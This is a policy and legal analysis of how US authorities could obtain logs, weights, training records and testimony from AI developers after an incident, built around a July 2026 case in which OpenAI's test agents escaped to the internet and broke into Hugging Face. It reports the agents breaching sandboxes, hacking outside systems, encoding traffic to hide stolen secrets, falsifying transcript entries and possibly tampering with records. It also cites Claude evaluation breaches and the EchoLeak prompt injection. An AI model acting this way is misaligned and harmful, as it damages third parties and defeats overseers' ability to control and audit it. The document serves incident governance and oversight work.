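# Compelling logs, weights and technical information from AI developers during an incident

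## What investigators need from an AI developer, and how much time they have

When an AI system causes harm or escapes its developer's control, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. A victim can often see little beyond what happened on its own network. Public authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom therefore depend on the developer for the rest, and have a range of legal powers to obtain it. Some require a company to report an incident, some let an authority order it to produce records, and a few let officials enter and inspect its premises. The powers differ in who may use them, what they cover, how quickly they get an answer and what happens to a company that refuses.

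The companies mainly involved are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models increasingly run as agents, software that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can take thousands of actions a day on other people's computers, so the records of one incident may be very large and held by several companies.

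In a well-documented case from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own research systems reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the intrusion, ended it, reported it to law enforcement and told the public, all before anyone had worked out whose agents they were.

### The first questions, and the records that answer them

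Responders first need to know which system is involved, whether it is still running, what it has reached, and whether anyone can stop it. Why the incident happened also matters, mostly for preventing the next one, and usually takes longer to establish.

Some of these questions went publicly unanswered for days. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July 2026. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) included a list from the security company Penligent of eight points that Penligent believed OpenAI had yet to disclose, including which models took part, what their task was and what they accessed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript because he wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking.

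Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say an investigator would need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. These would help the investigator examine the three kinds of cause the paper identifies: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent took in information, decided and acted. Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data. Public notices described the flaw, but to find out why Copilot complied, an investigator would need the email, the assistant's output and reasoning, the prompts in between, and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

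| Question | Records to ask for first | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which system is it? | Network and credential records, then model configuration | A matching credential may point to a company without pointing to a model |
| Is it still running? | Activity logs of current runs, a list of saved copies of the model | Related models under other names |
| What has it reached? | Network and credential records, transcripts, the victim's own logs | Victims that have noticed nothing |
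| Can anyone stop it? | Model configuration, staff testimony | Copies outside the developer's systems |
| Why did it happen? | Transcripts, weights, training records, staff testimony | Reasoning that the model did not write down |

Activity logs are time-stamped records of what an AI system and the computers around it did. A transcript records only one agent's run, including its inputs, its actions and, if the developer kept it, its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues use "activity logs" for both. They want a log for each component, including the filters and other code around the model, so that an investigator can tell which part failed. They warn that the written reasoning does not always accurately describe how the model reached its output.

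The July case gives some idea of how good such material is in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the research organisation METR produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions, and most lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no tampering it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different logs. Either way, an authority would want system logs from separate machines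 as well as transcripts, so that it could check one against another.

Network and credential records show which outside addresses a system contacted and which passwords, keys and access tokens it used. These records were the main evidence that identified the source in July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew much of what the intruder had done, but not which model was behind it. It found out on 20 July, when it compared findings with OpenAI. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname and an outside storage account that the agents had used.

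Some of the evidence was on a third party's systems. Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions. The company reconstructed them partly from logs it recovered from the third party's computing environment, which the agents had used as a base. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. An authority with only one set of logs would not be able to see that the two companies' accounts differ on details. For example, noze gives 04:01 UTC on 9 July for the agents' first commands on the third party's machine, while OpenAI's table of events gives 08:30.

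Model configuration includes the exact version used in a run, its standing instructions, the random seed and other settings, the tools available, and which safeguards were on. OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards it applies for customers, to measure the most the models could do. Its first public notice, OpenAI (2026), named one released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned a more capable unreleased one. METR later estimated that the unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so a request for records of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have covered only about one agent in twenty.

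Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds them can run the model, given suitable hardware and software, so moving them is dangerous. Investigators also need them to re-enact an incident, which Ezell and colleagues point out requires the same model version and runtime environment. METR's researchers could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. That precaution reduced the risk of further harm but also ruled out a re-enactment. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Investigators can answer the first four questions without holding the weights, however, and an instruction to keep them intact is probably enough in the first days.

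Training records cover the data, the feedback, the methods and the changes between versions. They help investigators judge whether the same thing will happen again, perhaps with a different model. When OpenAI reviewed written reasoning from training, it found that probing of out-of-bounds systems had increased during one of the runs that produced the main model. Any other model from that run would be worth examining.

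Investigators also need staff testimony, because logs can show when an alert occurred but only the people on call can explain why they let the work continue. METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers, partly to learn how OpenAI had assembled the datasets it was handing over.

OpenAI's answer to whether the system was still running kept changing, even though this looks like the easiest of the four questions. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models. On 29 July the company found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved copy from the same family, which had little traffic. If staff had told investigators in good faith on 23 July that nothing was still running, that answer would have been wrong for six days.

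### Four kinds of legal instrument

A reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority about an incident without being asked, so it can work even when the authority is unaware of the incident. However, the company writes the report and initially decides whether the event must be reported.

A compulsory demand is an order to hand over information, enforceable through a penalty or a court. One American form is the administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without a judge's prior approval but can usually enforce only through a court. In the United Kingdom, a regulator's written demand is called an information notice. To issue either one, the authority must know whom to send it to and have some idea of what to ask for.

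An authority can use a preservation request to tell a company to keep the records it already has, but needs another instrument to obtain them. It can make the request while knowing very little, because it does not yet have to say which records matter.

An examination power is a regulator's standing right to inspect a company's records, systems and premises. Officials can use it before they suspect anything, which no subpoena allows in quite the same way. It applies only to companies the regulator already supervises.

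Ezell and colleagues propose a similar division on technical grounds. They recommend that a routine incident report include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and a description of the tools. The developer would keep complete logs, training documentation and change histories available for investigators on request. The short report therefore suits a reporting duty and the full records suit a compulsory demand or an examination, though the scheme works only if the developer has kept those records.

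The main published accounts of the July incident came from voluntary disclosure, without legal compulsion. METR worked under an agreement with OpenAI that set the questions and dates in advance.

### Adding up the time

The time to usable information runs from the start of an incident until an authority holds evidence it can act on. It breaks down as follows:

time to usable information = detection + attribution + issuing the demand + response + objections + analysis

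Detection ends when somebody notices that something is wrong, and attribution ends when somebody can name the developer. To issue the demand, the authority has to find a legal basis, draft the document, get it signed and serve it. Response is the time the company takes to collect and deliver the records. Objections are disputes over scope, secrecy or jurisdiction, which may go to court. Analysis means using the delivered files to answer the investigators' questions, and it has few settled methods so far. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. When stages overlap, the total time is shorter than the sum of the stages. For instance, a company can hand over its logs while its lawyers are still arguing about the weights.

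The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date of the last recorded action, 13 July, which comes from Hugging Face's timeline. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
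| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal software server. Responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it, take it offline and preserve its storage. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online and resumes cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The last recorded action is at 14:14 on 13 July. |
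| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. It does not know whose agents they were. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. From 17:37 responders stop the evaluation runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face match credentials, a hostname and an account. OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
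| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account. |

The count starts with the internet access on 8 July. OpenAI's alert came eleven and a half days later. Attribution followed between 12 and 36 hours after that (OpenAI gives the day but not the hour), so the first two terms of the sum come to between 12 and 13 days. The total is the same from the victim's side, but the split is different. Hugging Face had detected the intruder by 13 July at the latest, five and a half days in, and it was then about a week before anyone could name OpenAI.

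An authority that relied on OpenAI's public notice could have started work on 21 July. If it had issued a demand that day and OpenAI had complied within 24 hours without objecting, the first files would have arrived on 22 July, two weeks after the incident began and nine days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. Investigators would then have had to read them. METR, which had OpenAI's cooperation, published on 26 August, seven weeks after the incident began.

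A faster subpoena would therefore not have helped Hugging Face in time, but faster detection might have. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would put detection at 10 July or a little earlier. The estimate is OpenAI's own and was made in hindsight, but it concerns the time to detection, which was the largest part of the total delay.

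The choice of 8 July as the start is also open to question. The alert of 27 June came eleven days earlier, and the people who investigated it correctly linked the activity to an evaluation. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident over a compromise that its own agents had caused, and on 6 July it told the server software's vendor about the flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' message board. An internal team had also observed disallowed internet access by an agent around 26 May. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the agents' activity on Hugging Face that day was connected to the July intrusion. Even so, counting from 26 May would make the time to attribution 55 days instead of 12 or 13.

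A compulsory demand would not have revealed these early signs, because no authority had a reason to send one. A reporting duty could have revealed them if it covered a compromise inside the developer's own systems with no outside victim. An examiner with regular access to the company's security records could also have found them. Even then, there would have been little time to act, because OpenAI opened its incident at 19:50 on 5 July, 52 hours before the agents reached the internet.

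### Records that expire before anyone asks for them

The sum does not include preservation, but without it investigators may have nothing left to analyse. If a company makes a record on day *t* and deletes such records after *r* days, the record survives only if preservation begins by day *t* + *r*.

Ezell and colleagues give real values for *r*. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers choose an arrangement that stored nothing by default. For those customers *r* is zero, so even a preservation request made the same day is too late.

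These periods apply to customers. OpenAI's research systems evidently kept some records for longer, since its report dates events back to April 2026. If those systems had deleted records after 30 days, preserving them on 20 July would have saved only those from 20 June onwards, including records of the first alert on 27 June. Records of the first post on the agents' message board, on 12 May, would have been deleted on 11 June, and those of the internet access on 26 May would have been deleted on 25 June, two days before the alert. An authority that waited for METR's report on 26 August before asking for records to be kept would have found nothing older than 27 July, and all records of the intrusion would have been lost.

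Delays of that length do happen. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a case in which a Claude model got into outside systems during an evaluation in January 2026. Anthropic discovered this in August, at least six months later, and could do so because the transcript still existed. If the same thing had happened in ordinary customer traffic, under the 30-day default, the record would have disappeared by early March.

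Responders also destroy evidence when they clean up, and in July this perhaps mattered more than scheduled deletion. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding a whole cluster, and Hugging Face rebuilt its own affected machines. Both had good reason to. It is less clear what was lost in the earlier rebuild, on 6 July. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old server's storage the day before, while METR writes that, by OpenAI's account, the switch to a new server wiped the cache and erased every message on the earlier board. Both can be true if OpenAI copied the storage before the switch. An investigator would have to know enough about the rebuild to ask whether it did.

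Agents could also tamper with the record. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the systems that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the board in any way that matters, but says it cannot rule this out.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation seems likely, and set longer periods from the start for agents that handle money, use people's accounts or encounter dangerous information. This would help with customers' agents, but a rule limited to commercial use would have missed the July agents, which did not belong to customers.

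### Asking before anyone knows whose agents they are

From 16 to 20 July, even an authority with every available legal power would not have known whom to use it on. In its disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned that the model behind the attack might have been a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Neither possibility would have led an investigator to a frontier developer's internal test systems.

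Suppose that on 16 July an authority had asked every frontier developer whether any of its models, in service or under test, had gained access to Hugging Face's systems in the past ten days. OpenAI would quite possibly have answered that it knew of nothing, which would have been honest but would not have helped investigators. The next day, it was asking Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data were safe.

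A better question would have required developers to search their records. Hugging Face had by then mapped the credentials the intruder touched and extracted technical traces of the attack. An authority could have passed these on and told each developer to look for them in its network records, transcripts and any recent security incidents. OpenAI held matching material, and once it had an alert to work from, it found the link within a day and a half. At that pace, a search that began on 16 July would have found the link on the 17th or 18th, two or three days earlier than OpenAI did. That would also have been before 19 July, when agents in the same research environment took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

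This estimate is optimistic because OpenAI's responders knew on 19 July which server and which evaluation to examine, and the outside storage account they found led them to the credentials. A company without such leads has to search tens of thousands of runs. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face had identified the OpenAI hostname by 16 July or only by the time the two companies spoke.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and compromised real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic published the result on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's notice. That result did not include the January case. The fuller account was based on a search of about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web. A developer that searches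 in good faith can therefore produce a substantial answer in a little over a week, but the answer may still be incomplete. An authority should probably treat a first "no" as provisional and ask what the company searched.

The same episode is the best argument for asking every developer. According to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*, two of the three affected organisations reportedly did not know anything had happened until Anthropic contacted them. If no victim complains, an authority has no incident to attribute and so cannot direct a demand to a single named company. A general question can uncover such cases by accident, as OpenAI's disclosure in effect did.

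The question would not have helped if the attacker had been running an open-weight model on rented machines. Every developer could have correctly answered no, and the authority would have narrowed its search after some days' work in each company. A preservation request to all of them on 16 July would have taken much less work. Under a 30-day rule, it would have saved everything back to 16 June, whoever turned out to be responsible. But both the question and the request need a legal power that an authority can use on a group of companies before it suspects any one of them.

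## Surveys and subpoenas under section 705 of the US Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is probably the closest existing federal law to a power to compel information from AI developers during an incident. The 1950 Act lets the President steer American industry for national defence. Section 705, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555, lets the President collect information for that purpose from "any person", suspected of wrongdoing or not. The Biden administration used it in 2024 to question AI developers about their most powerful models. The government could use it again on the first day of an incident if the law is still in force and the incident counts as a matter of national defence.

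### In force until 11 December 2026

Section 705 was in force on 6 December 2026, but Congress had renewed it only until 11 December. All but four sections of the Act, including section 705, expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the four exceptions. Congress has renewed the expiring sections at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). These sections have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025.

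After the 2025 lapse, Congress renewed the Act three times for short periods. The first renewal ran to 30 January 2026. The second, in the annual defence law, ran to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The third, in a stopgap spending law, moved the expiry date to 11 December. The Congressional Record (2026) prints that clause under 1 September, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the President signed the law the next day. Accounts written before September give the older expiry date.

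Another short renewal looks likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that lawmakers expected another stopgap funding law. The White House had suggested funding the government to 31 March, and some Democrats preferred February. KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) shows that Congress still faced the deadline on 6 December. A new stopgap would extend section 705 only if it included a separate clause renewing the Act, as the September law did.

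It is unclear what would happen to section 705 if the Act lapsed. The U.S. Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* gives the President the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On one reading, officials could keep sending demands until December 2028. But the expiry clause also covers section 705, and an expired provision cannot easily keep itself in force. The government would reply that the two-year clause would otherwise have no effect. Perhaps the most plausible reading is that officials would have two years to finish enforcing what they began under the Act but could not open new inquiries. A company that received a new demand on 12 December would have a respectable reason to challenge it in court, and during an incident the delay could matter more than the ruling.

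Congress is also considering a longer renewal, H.R. 7688 (the DPA Modernization Act of 2026), which would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and change section 705. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it still had no Senate counterpart in mid-August. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for withholding information and for leaks of confidential answers by officials.

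The bill would also stop the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines broadly as information whose loss or unauthorised disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. People discuss their health, work and legal problems with AI models, so investigators who wanted customer transcripts would probably have to accept heavy redaction. The ban would have mattered less in July, when the agents were running OpenAI's own evaluations.

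The House has passed a renewal of the Act to 2031 as part of its defence bill, by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. Members had proposed two ways to renew it. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed a full DPA Modernization Act, while *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed a one-sentence change of date, which would leave the fines and scope of section 705 as they are.

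### Who may use it, and for what

The Act gives the section 705 power to the President. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegates most powers under Title VII, which contains section 705, to the heads of the agencies that carry out the Act, and they can delegate further. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, is the main user of section 705 in practice. President Trump amended the 2012 order twice in 2026. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) describes the later amendment, which lets the Interior and Energy departments act independently on certain energy matters. This amendment does not seem to affect Commerce's surveys, but an agency lawyer would check the amended order before signing anything.

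Officials may collect information either to enforce or administer the Act, including regulations and orders under it, or to study whether American industry can support the national defence. PolicyRisk's *§4555 Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel* (2026) includes the second purpose in its summary of the section. The Act defines national defence to include military production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. An incident in which AI agents threatened a power grid or a hospital network would fit that definition quite easily, but officials would need to explain more fully how the break-in at Hugging Face fits it.

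Before officials use the power, a competent authority has to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials have to make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. The second condition would have been easy to meet in July, because no agency is known to have held OpenAI's logs. It becomes harder to meet once a company has reported the incident to another agency, because Commerce would then have to review that report and explain what was missing from it.

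### Surveys, subpoenas, inspections and testimony

Section 705 allows the President to act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and officials do not have to try the mildest method first. A survey is a written questionnaire with a deadline. It would have been a good way to ask every developer on 16 July about the credentials and technical traces from Hugging Face. Commerce could also require each company to list the records it searched.

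A subpoena is better for records that investigators can already describe, such as the network logs of a particular cluster between two dates. Sworn testimony would help investigators understand decisions that they can't explain from the logs. Anyone who testifies under subpoena may bring a lawyer and keep a record of the testimony.

Officials may also inspect premises, property and records. This may be the most useful method for weights, because an investigator could examine or test a model on the developer's machines without moving it. For books, records and other documents, the statute lets a company keep the originals where they are if it supplies a sworn copy in time or agrees with the government on what they contain. That rule was written for paper, and it is uncertain whether weights count as documents. A sworn copy of a set of weights would also be just as dangerous as the original.

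Section 705 also lets the President require a person to keep records. Commerce could therefore include a preservation instruction in the same letter as its first questions, and the company would have to stop routine deletion on receipt.

Commerce implements section 705 through Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Anyone who receives a survey or other request for information must answer it completely by the date in the covering letter. Aggregate figures do not count as a complete answer if the survey asked for specific ones. The rules set no minimum response time, so the letter could give a company two days or 30.

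A company can ask for more time or for an exemption, but the original deadline stands until Commerce agrees to change it. Extensions are normally no longer than two weeks. The grounds for exemption include having no physical presence in the United States and having no connection with the subject of the survey. A private confidentiality agreement is not grounds for exemption, so a developer could not refuse to hand over an agent's transcript just because it had promised a customer to keep it secret.

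Most of these surveys are slow and fairly uncontroversial. In November 2026 the Pentagon and Commerce announced one on additive manufacturing, which goes to about 500 entities, according to Newsroom America. The staff who design these surveys know how to get comparable answers from a whole industry. They may have less experience reading AI agent transcripts, and an incident survey would need technical help from elsewhere in government.

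### What happens to a company that refuses

If a company ignores a survey, Commerce can subpoena the same information. If the company ignores the subpoena too, the government can apply to a federal district court where the company is based or does business. The court may order the company to testify or produce documents and may punish continued refusal as contempt, according to the text in vLex's *50 U.S.C. § 4555 Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*.

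Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law may raise the maximum fine for an organisation to $200,000. A frontier developer would not worry much about either amount, or about H.R. 7688's $100,000. Prison for an individual executive is a more serious threat, but prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was wilful, which is difficult if lawyers have raised a plausible objection. In practice, the main threat is probably a contempt order, because a court can increase the sanctions until the company complies.

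If a company that answers asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, as FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 4555* (2024) sets out. This protection gives developers less reason to resist, but it could slow the response to a live incident. For example, a developer's answer might contain the address of a machine that its agents had taken over, and the confidentiality clause has no express exception for warning the machine's owner, a state attorney general or a regulator in Europe. Commerce could avoid some of the delay by asking the developer to agree to specified disclosures when it answers.

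### Whether five companies are too few for the Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires an agency to consult the public and get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The ordinary process takes months because it includes a 60-day comment period and then a further review. An agency that wrongly skips this process may be unable to punish anyone for not answering.

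A demand to five developers is below the threshold of ten recipients, which the budget office counts over any 12 months. But its regulations also presume that a set of questions involves ten or more if it goes to all or a substantial majority of an industry. If there are only five or six frontier developers, a demand to five of them would probably trigger that presumption. Commerce could try to rebut it by pointing out that five is fewer than ten, or it could define the industry more widely to include the many companies that train smaller models. Either argument might work, but officials would not want to make it for the first time in court.

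Officials have other ways to avoid the delay. The Paperwork Reduction Act exempts investigations of specific companies, which would cover a subpoena to OpenAI after 21 July better than a general inquiry on 16 July. Commerce has also long run its industrial surveys under a standing approval, and could ask the budget office to treat the new questions as part of it. An agency can also request emergency approval when the normal process would probably lead to public harm. This approval lasts up to 180 days, and the agency proposes the date by which it needs an answer. The Act should therefore delay a well-prepared Commerce Department by days at most, and not at all if officials had drafted the questions and cleared them in advance.

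### The reporting duty of 2023 and the rule that never took effect

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was the first large use of section 705 on AI. It directed Commerce to require ongoing reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could pose serious risks to security. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. A separate duty covered owners of very large computing clusters.

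The order gave Commerce 90 days, and the department sent its first survey to developers in January 2024. Officials later described the survey as a pilot. Commerce started with no procedure and took about three months to get the questionnaire to the leading developers, which was quick for a new federal reporting scheme but would be far too slow during an incident.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, that would have made the reports regular by adding a section to Part 702. Each quarter, a company would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large enough cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, giving the company 30 days to answer them and seven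 days to answer any request for clarification. The questions could have covered the subjects in the 2023 order and other information about a model's safety and reliability.

Under those deadlines, the notification for the second quarter of 2026 would have been due on 15 July, two days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. If the bureau had sent questions that same day, the answers would have been due on 14 August, more than three weeks after OpenAI's public notice. The quarterly cycle did not require companies to report incidents when they happened. The rule might still have helped officials start an emergency inquiry, because they could have learned from earlier reports that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and whom to call about it.

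President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty that depended on it. The proposed rule never became final. The revocation did not repeal section 705 or Part 702, which both predate the order, so a president could start a new AI survey without needing Congress to do anything except renew the Act.

### Stretching a production law

Critics of the 2023 order objected that Congress wrote the Act to get goods produced. Its other main powers let the government have its own contracts filled first and pay for new factories, and the power to gather information exists to support them. On this view, officials who demand safety-test results from a private company are regulating a technology under a law that contains no provision for regulating it. The objection was stronger because the reports were continuing, and a permanent duty on every developer looks more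 like a licensing scheme than a study.

The defenders' reading fits the wording better. The sentence on industry studies does not require the government to be buying anything, and "capabilities" can reasonably include whether a product is dependable. If the armed forces use a model, they need to know whether a foreign government could steal its weights or whether the model sometimes attacks other people's computers. The bureau justified its proposed rule on roughly these grounds. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a president may need extensive information from private industry to use the Act effectively. H.R. 7688 would set up a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies affect activities essential to defence, and it lists AI among the fields to consider. That suggests its sponsors regard AI as part of the Act's subject, though an unpassed bill is weak evidence of what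 the existing law means.

An emergency demand avoids part of the dispute because it is a single inquiry and imposes no permanent duty, but its purpose is more open to question. Commerce could defend a study of whether the models used by defence agencies and their suppliers can break out of test environments, and incident logs would be highly relevant to it. It would have more trouble defending a search for the person at OpenAI who had ignored an alert, which is closer to law enforcement. The written definition of scope and purpose that the statute requires would therefore matter a great deal if a company challenged the demand in court, on constitutional or other grounds.

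### Why the threat to Anthropic was different

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The dispute concerned Title I, which lets the President require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A Title I order, if upheld in court, might have given the Pentagon access to the model without those limits, but it would not have given anyone a right to read Anthropic's incident logs.

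Under section 705, Commerce could make Anthropic explain what Claude had done in an outside company's systems, but could not make Anthropic supply Claude or change its terms of use. H.R. 7688 would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, while the Congressional Research Service describes no such limit on collecting information under section 705. Still, if the government has recently threatened a company under one part of the Act, the company's lawyers may be suspicious of a survey under another part.

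### A timetable for five developers

Suppose Commerce decides to send the same short set of questions to five frontier developers and instruct them to keep records. The law sets almost none of the durations below, so they are estimates unless marked otherwise in the table. The estimates assume that senior officials are available and that a draft already exists.

| Step | Source of the step | Time |
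| --- | --- | --- |
| An official defines the scope and purpose | Statutory | 4–12 hours, estimated |
| Staff check whether any agency already has the data | Statutory | Done in the same 4–12 hours, estimated |
| Lawyers settle the Paperwork Reduction Act question | Statutory, under that Act | 0–3 days, estimated |
| Staff finish, sign and serve the demands | Estimated; the statute sets no procedure | 12–24 hours, estimated |
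| Companies stop deleting records | Statutory power, if the demand includes it | Up to 24 hours after service, estimated |
| Companies answer | Statutory power; Commerce chooses the deadline | 2–5 days after service, estimated |
| Commerce grants an extension | Regulatory | Normally up to 2 weeks, set by regulation |
| After a refusal, Commerce issues a subpoena and waits for its deadline | Statutory | 4–9 days, estimated |
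| A district court orders compliance | Statutory | 1–4 weeks, estimated |

Cooperative companies provide their first answers in just under three days to nine and a half days. A two-week extension raises the upper figure to about three and a half weeks. If a company refuses both the survey and the subpoena, the process takes between two and almost seven weeks, not counting any appeal. Commerce could save four to nine days by starting with a subpoena, but it would have to describe the records more precisely when it knows least about them.

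If Commerce had begun on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its disclosure, it would have received answers on Sunday 19 July in the best case. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records on their own on 20 July, so the answers would have allowed attribution about a day sooner. On the slower schedule, Commerce would have received the answers on about 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public.

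The instruction to keep records could have made more difference. On the fast schedule, all five companies would have received it by 17 July and stopped routine deletion by the 18th, a day before OpenAI began reinstalling compromised machines. OpenAI would still have needed to clean those machines, but it would have been legally required to copy the records on them first.

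## Duties to report incidents under CIRCIA and state AI laws

Commerce can send a section 705 survey only after it has learned of an incident. A reporting duty is meant to make the company tell an authority without being asked. The main federal duty, in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), does not yet bind anyone. California has had a reporting duty for frontier developers since 1 January 2026, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. Probably none of the three duties, as they now stand, would have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

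### The steps in a CIRCIA report

Reports under CIRCIA go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* traces the law to the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, which raised concerns that voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major incidents.

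The duty falls on a "covered entity", a term that Congress left CISA to define by rule. According to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), the definition CISA proposed in 2024 would cover an organisation in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors if it is too large to count as a small business or meets a criterion specific to its sector.

A covered entity has to report a "covered cyber incident". Under the proposal, an incident qualifies if it has at least one of these effects:

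- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party, such as a cloud provider

The affected system does not itself have to be critical infrastructure.

The company must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an incident has occurred. The statute forbids CISA from setting a shorter deadline. Reasonable belief does not require certainty, but a company that misreads the signs may take weeks to reach it. OpenAI's staff traced the alert of 27 June to an evaluation and let the run continue, so the 72 hours would probably not have started that day. A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to be a covered incident.

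After the first report, the company must promptly send a supplement whenever it has substantial new or different information, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. It must also preserve relevant data. The final rule will set which data it must keep and for how long; the 2024 proposal included log entries and set a two-year period. This preservation duty could be the most useful part of CIRCIA for AI incidents, because a two-year requirement would override a 30-day deletion schedule.

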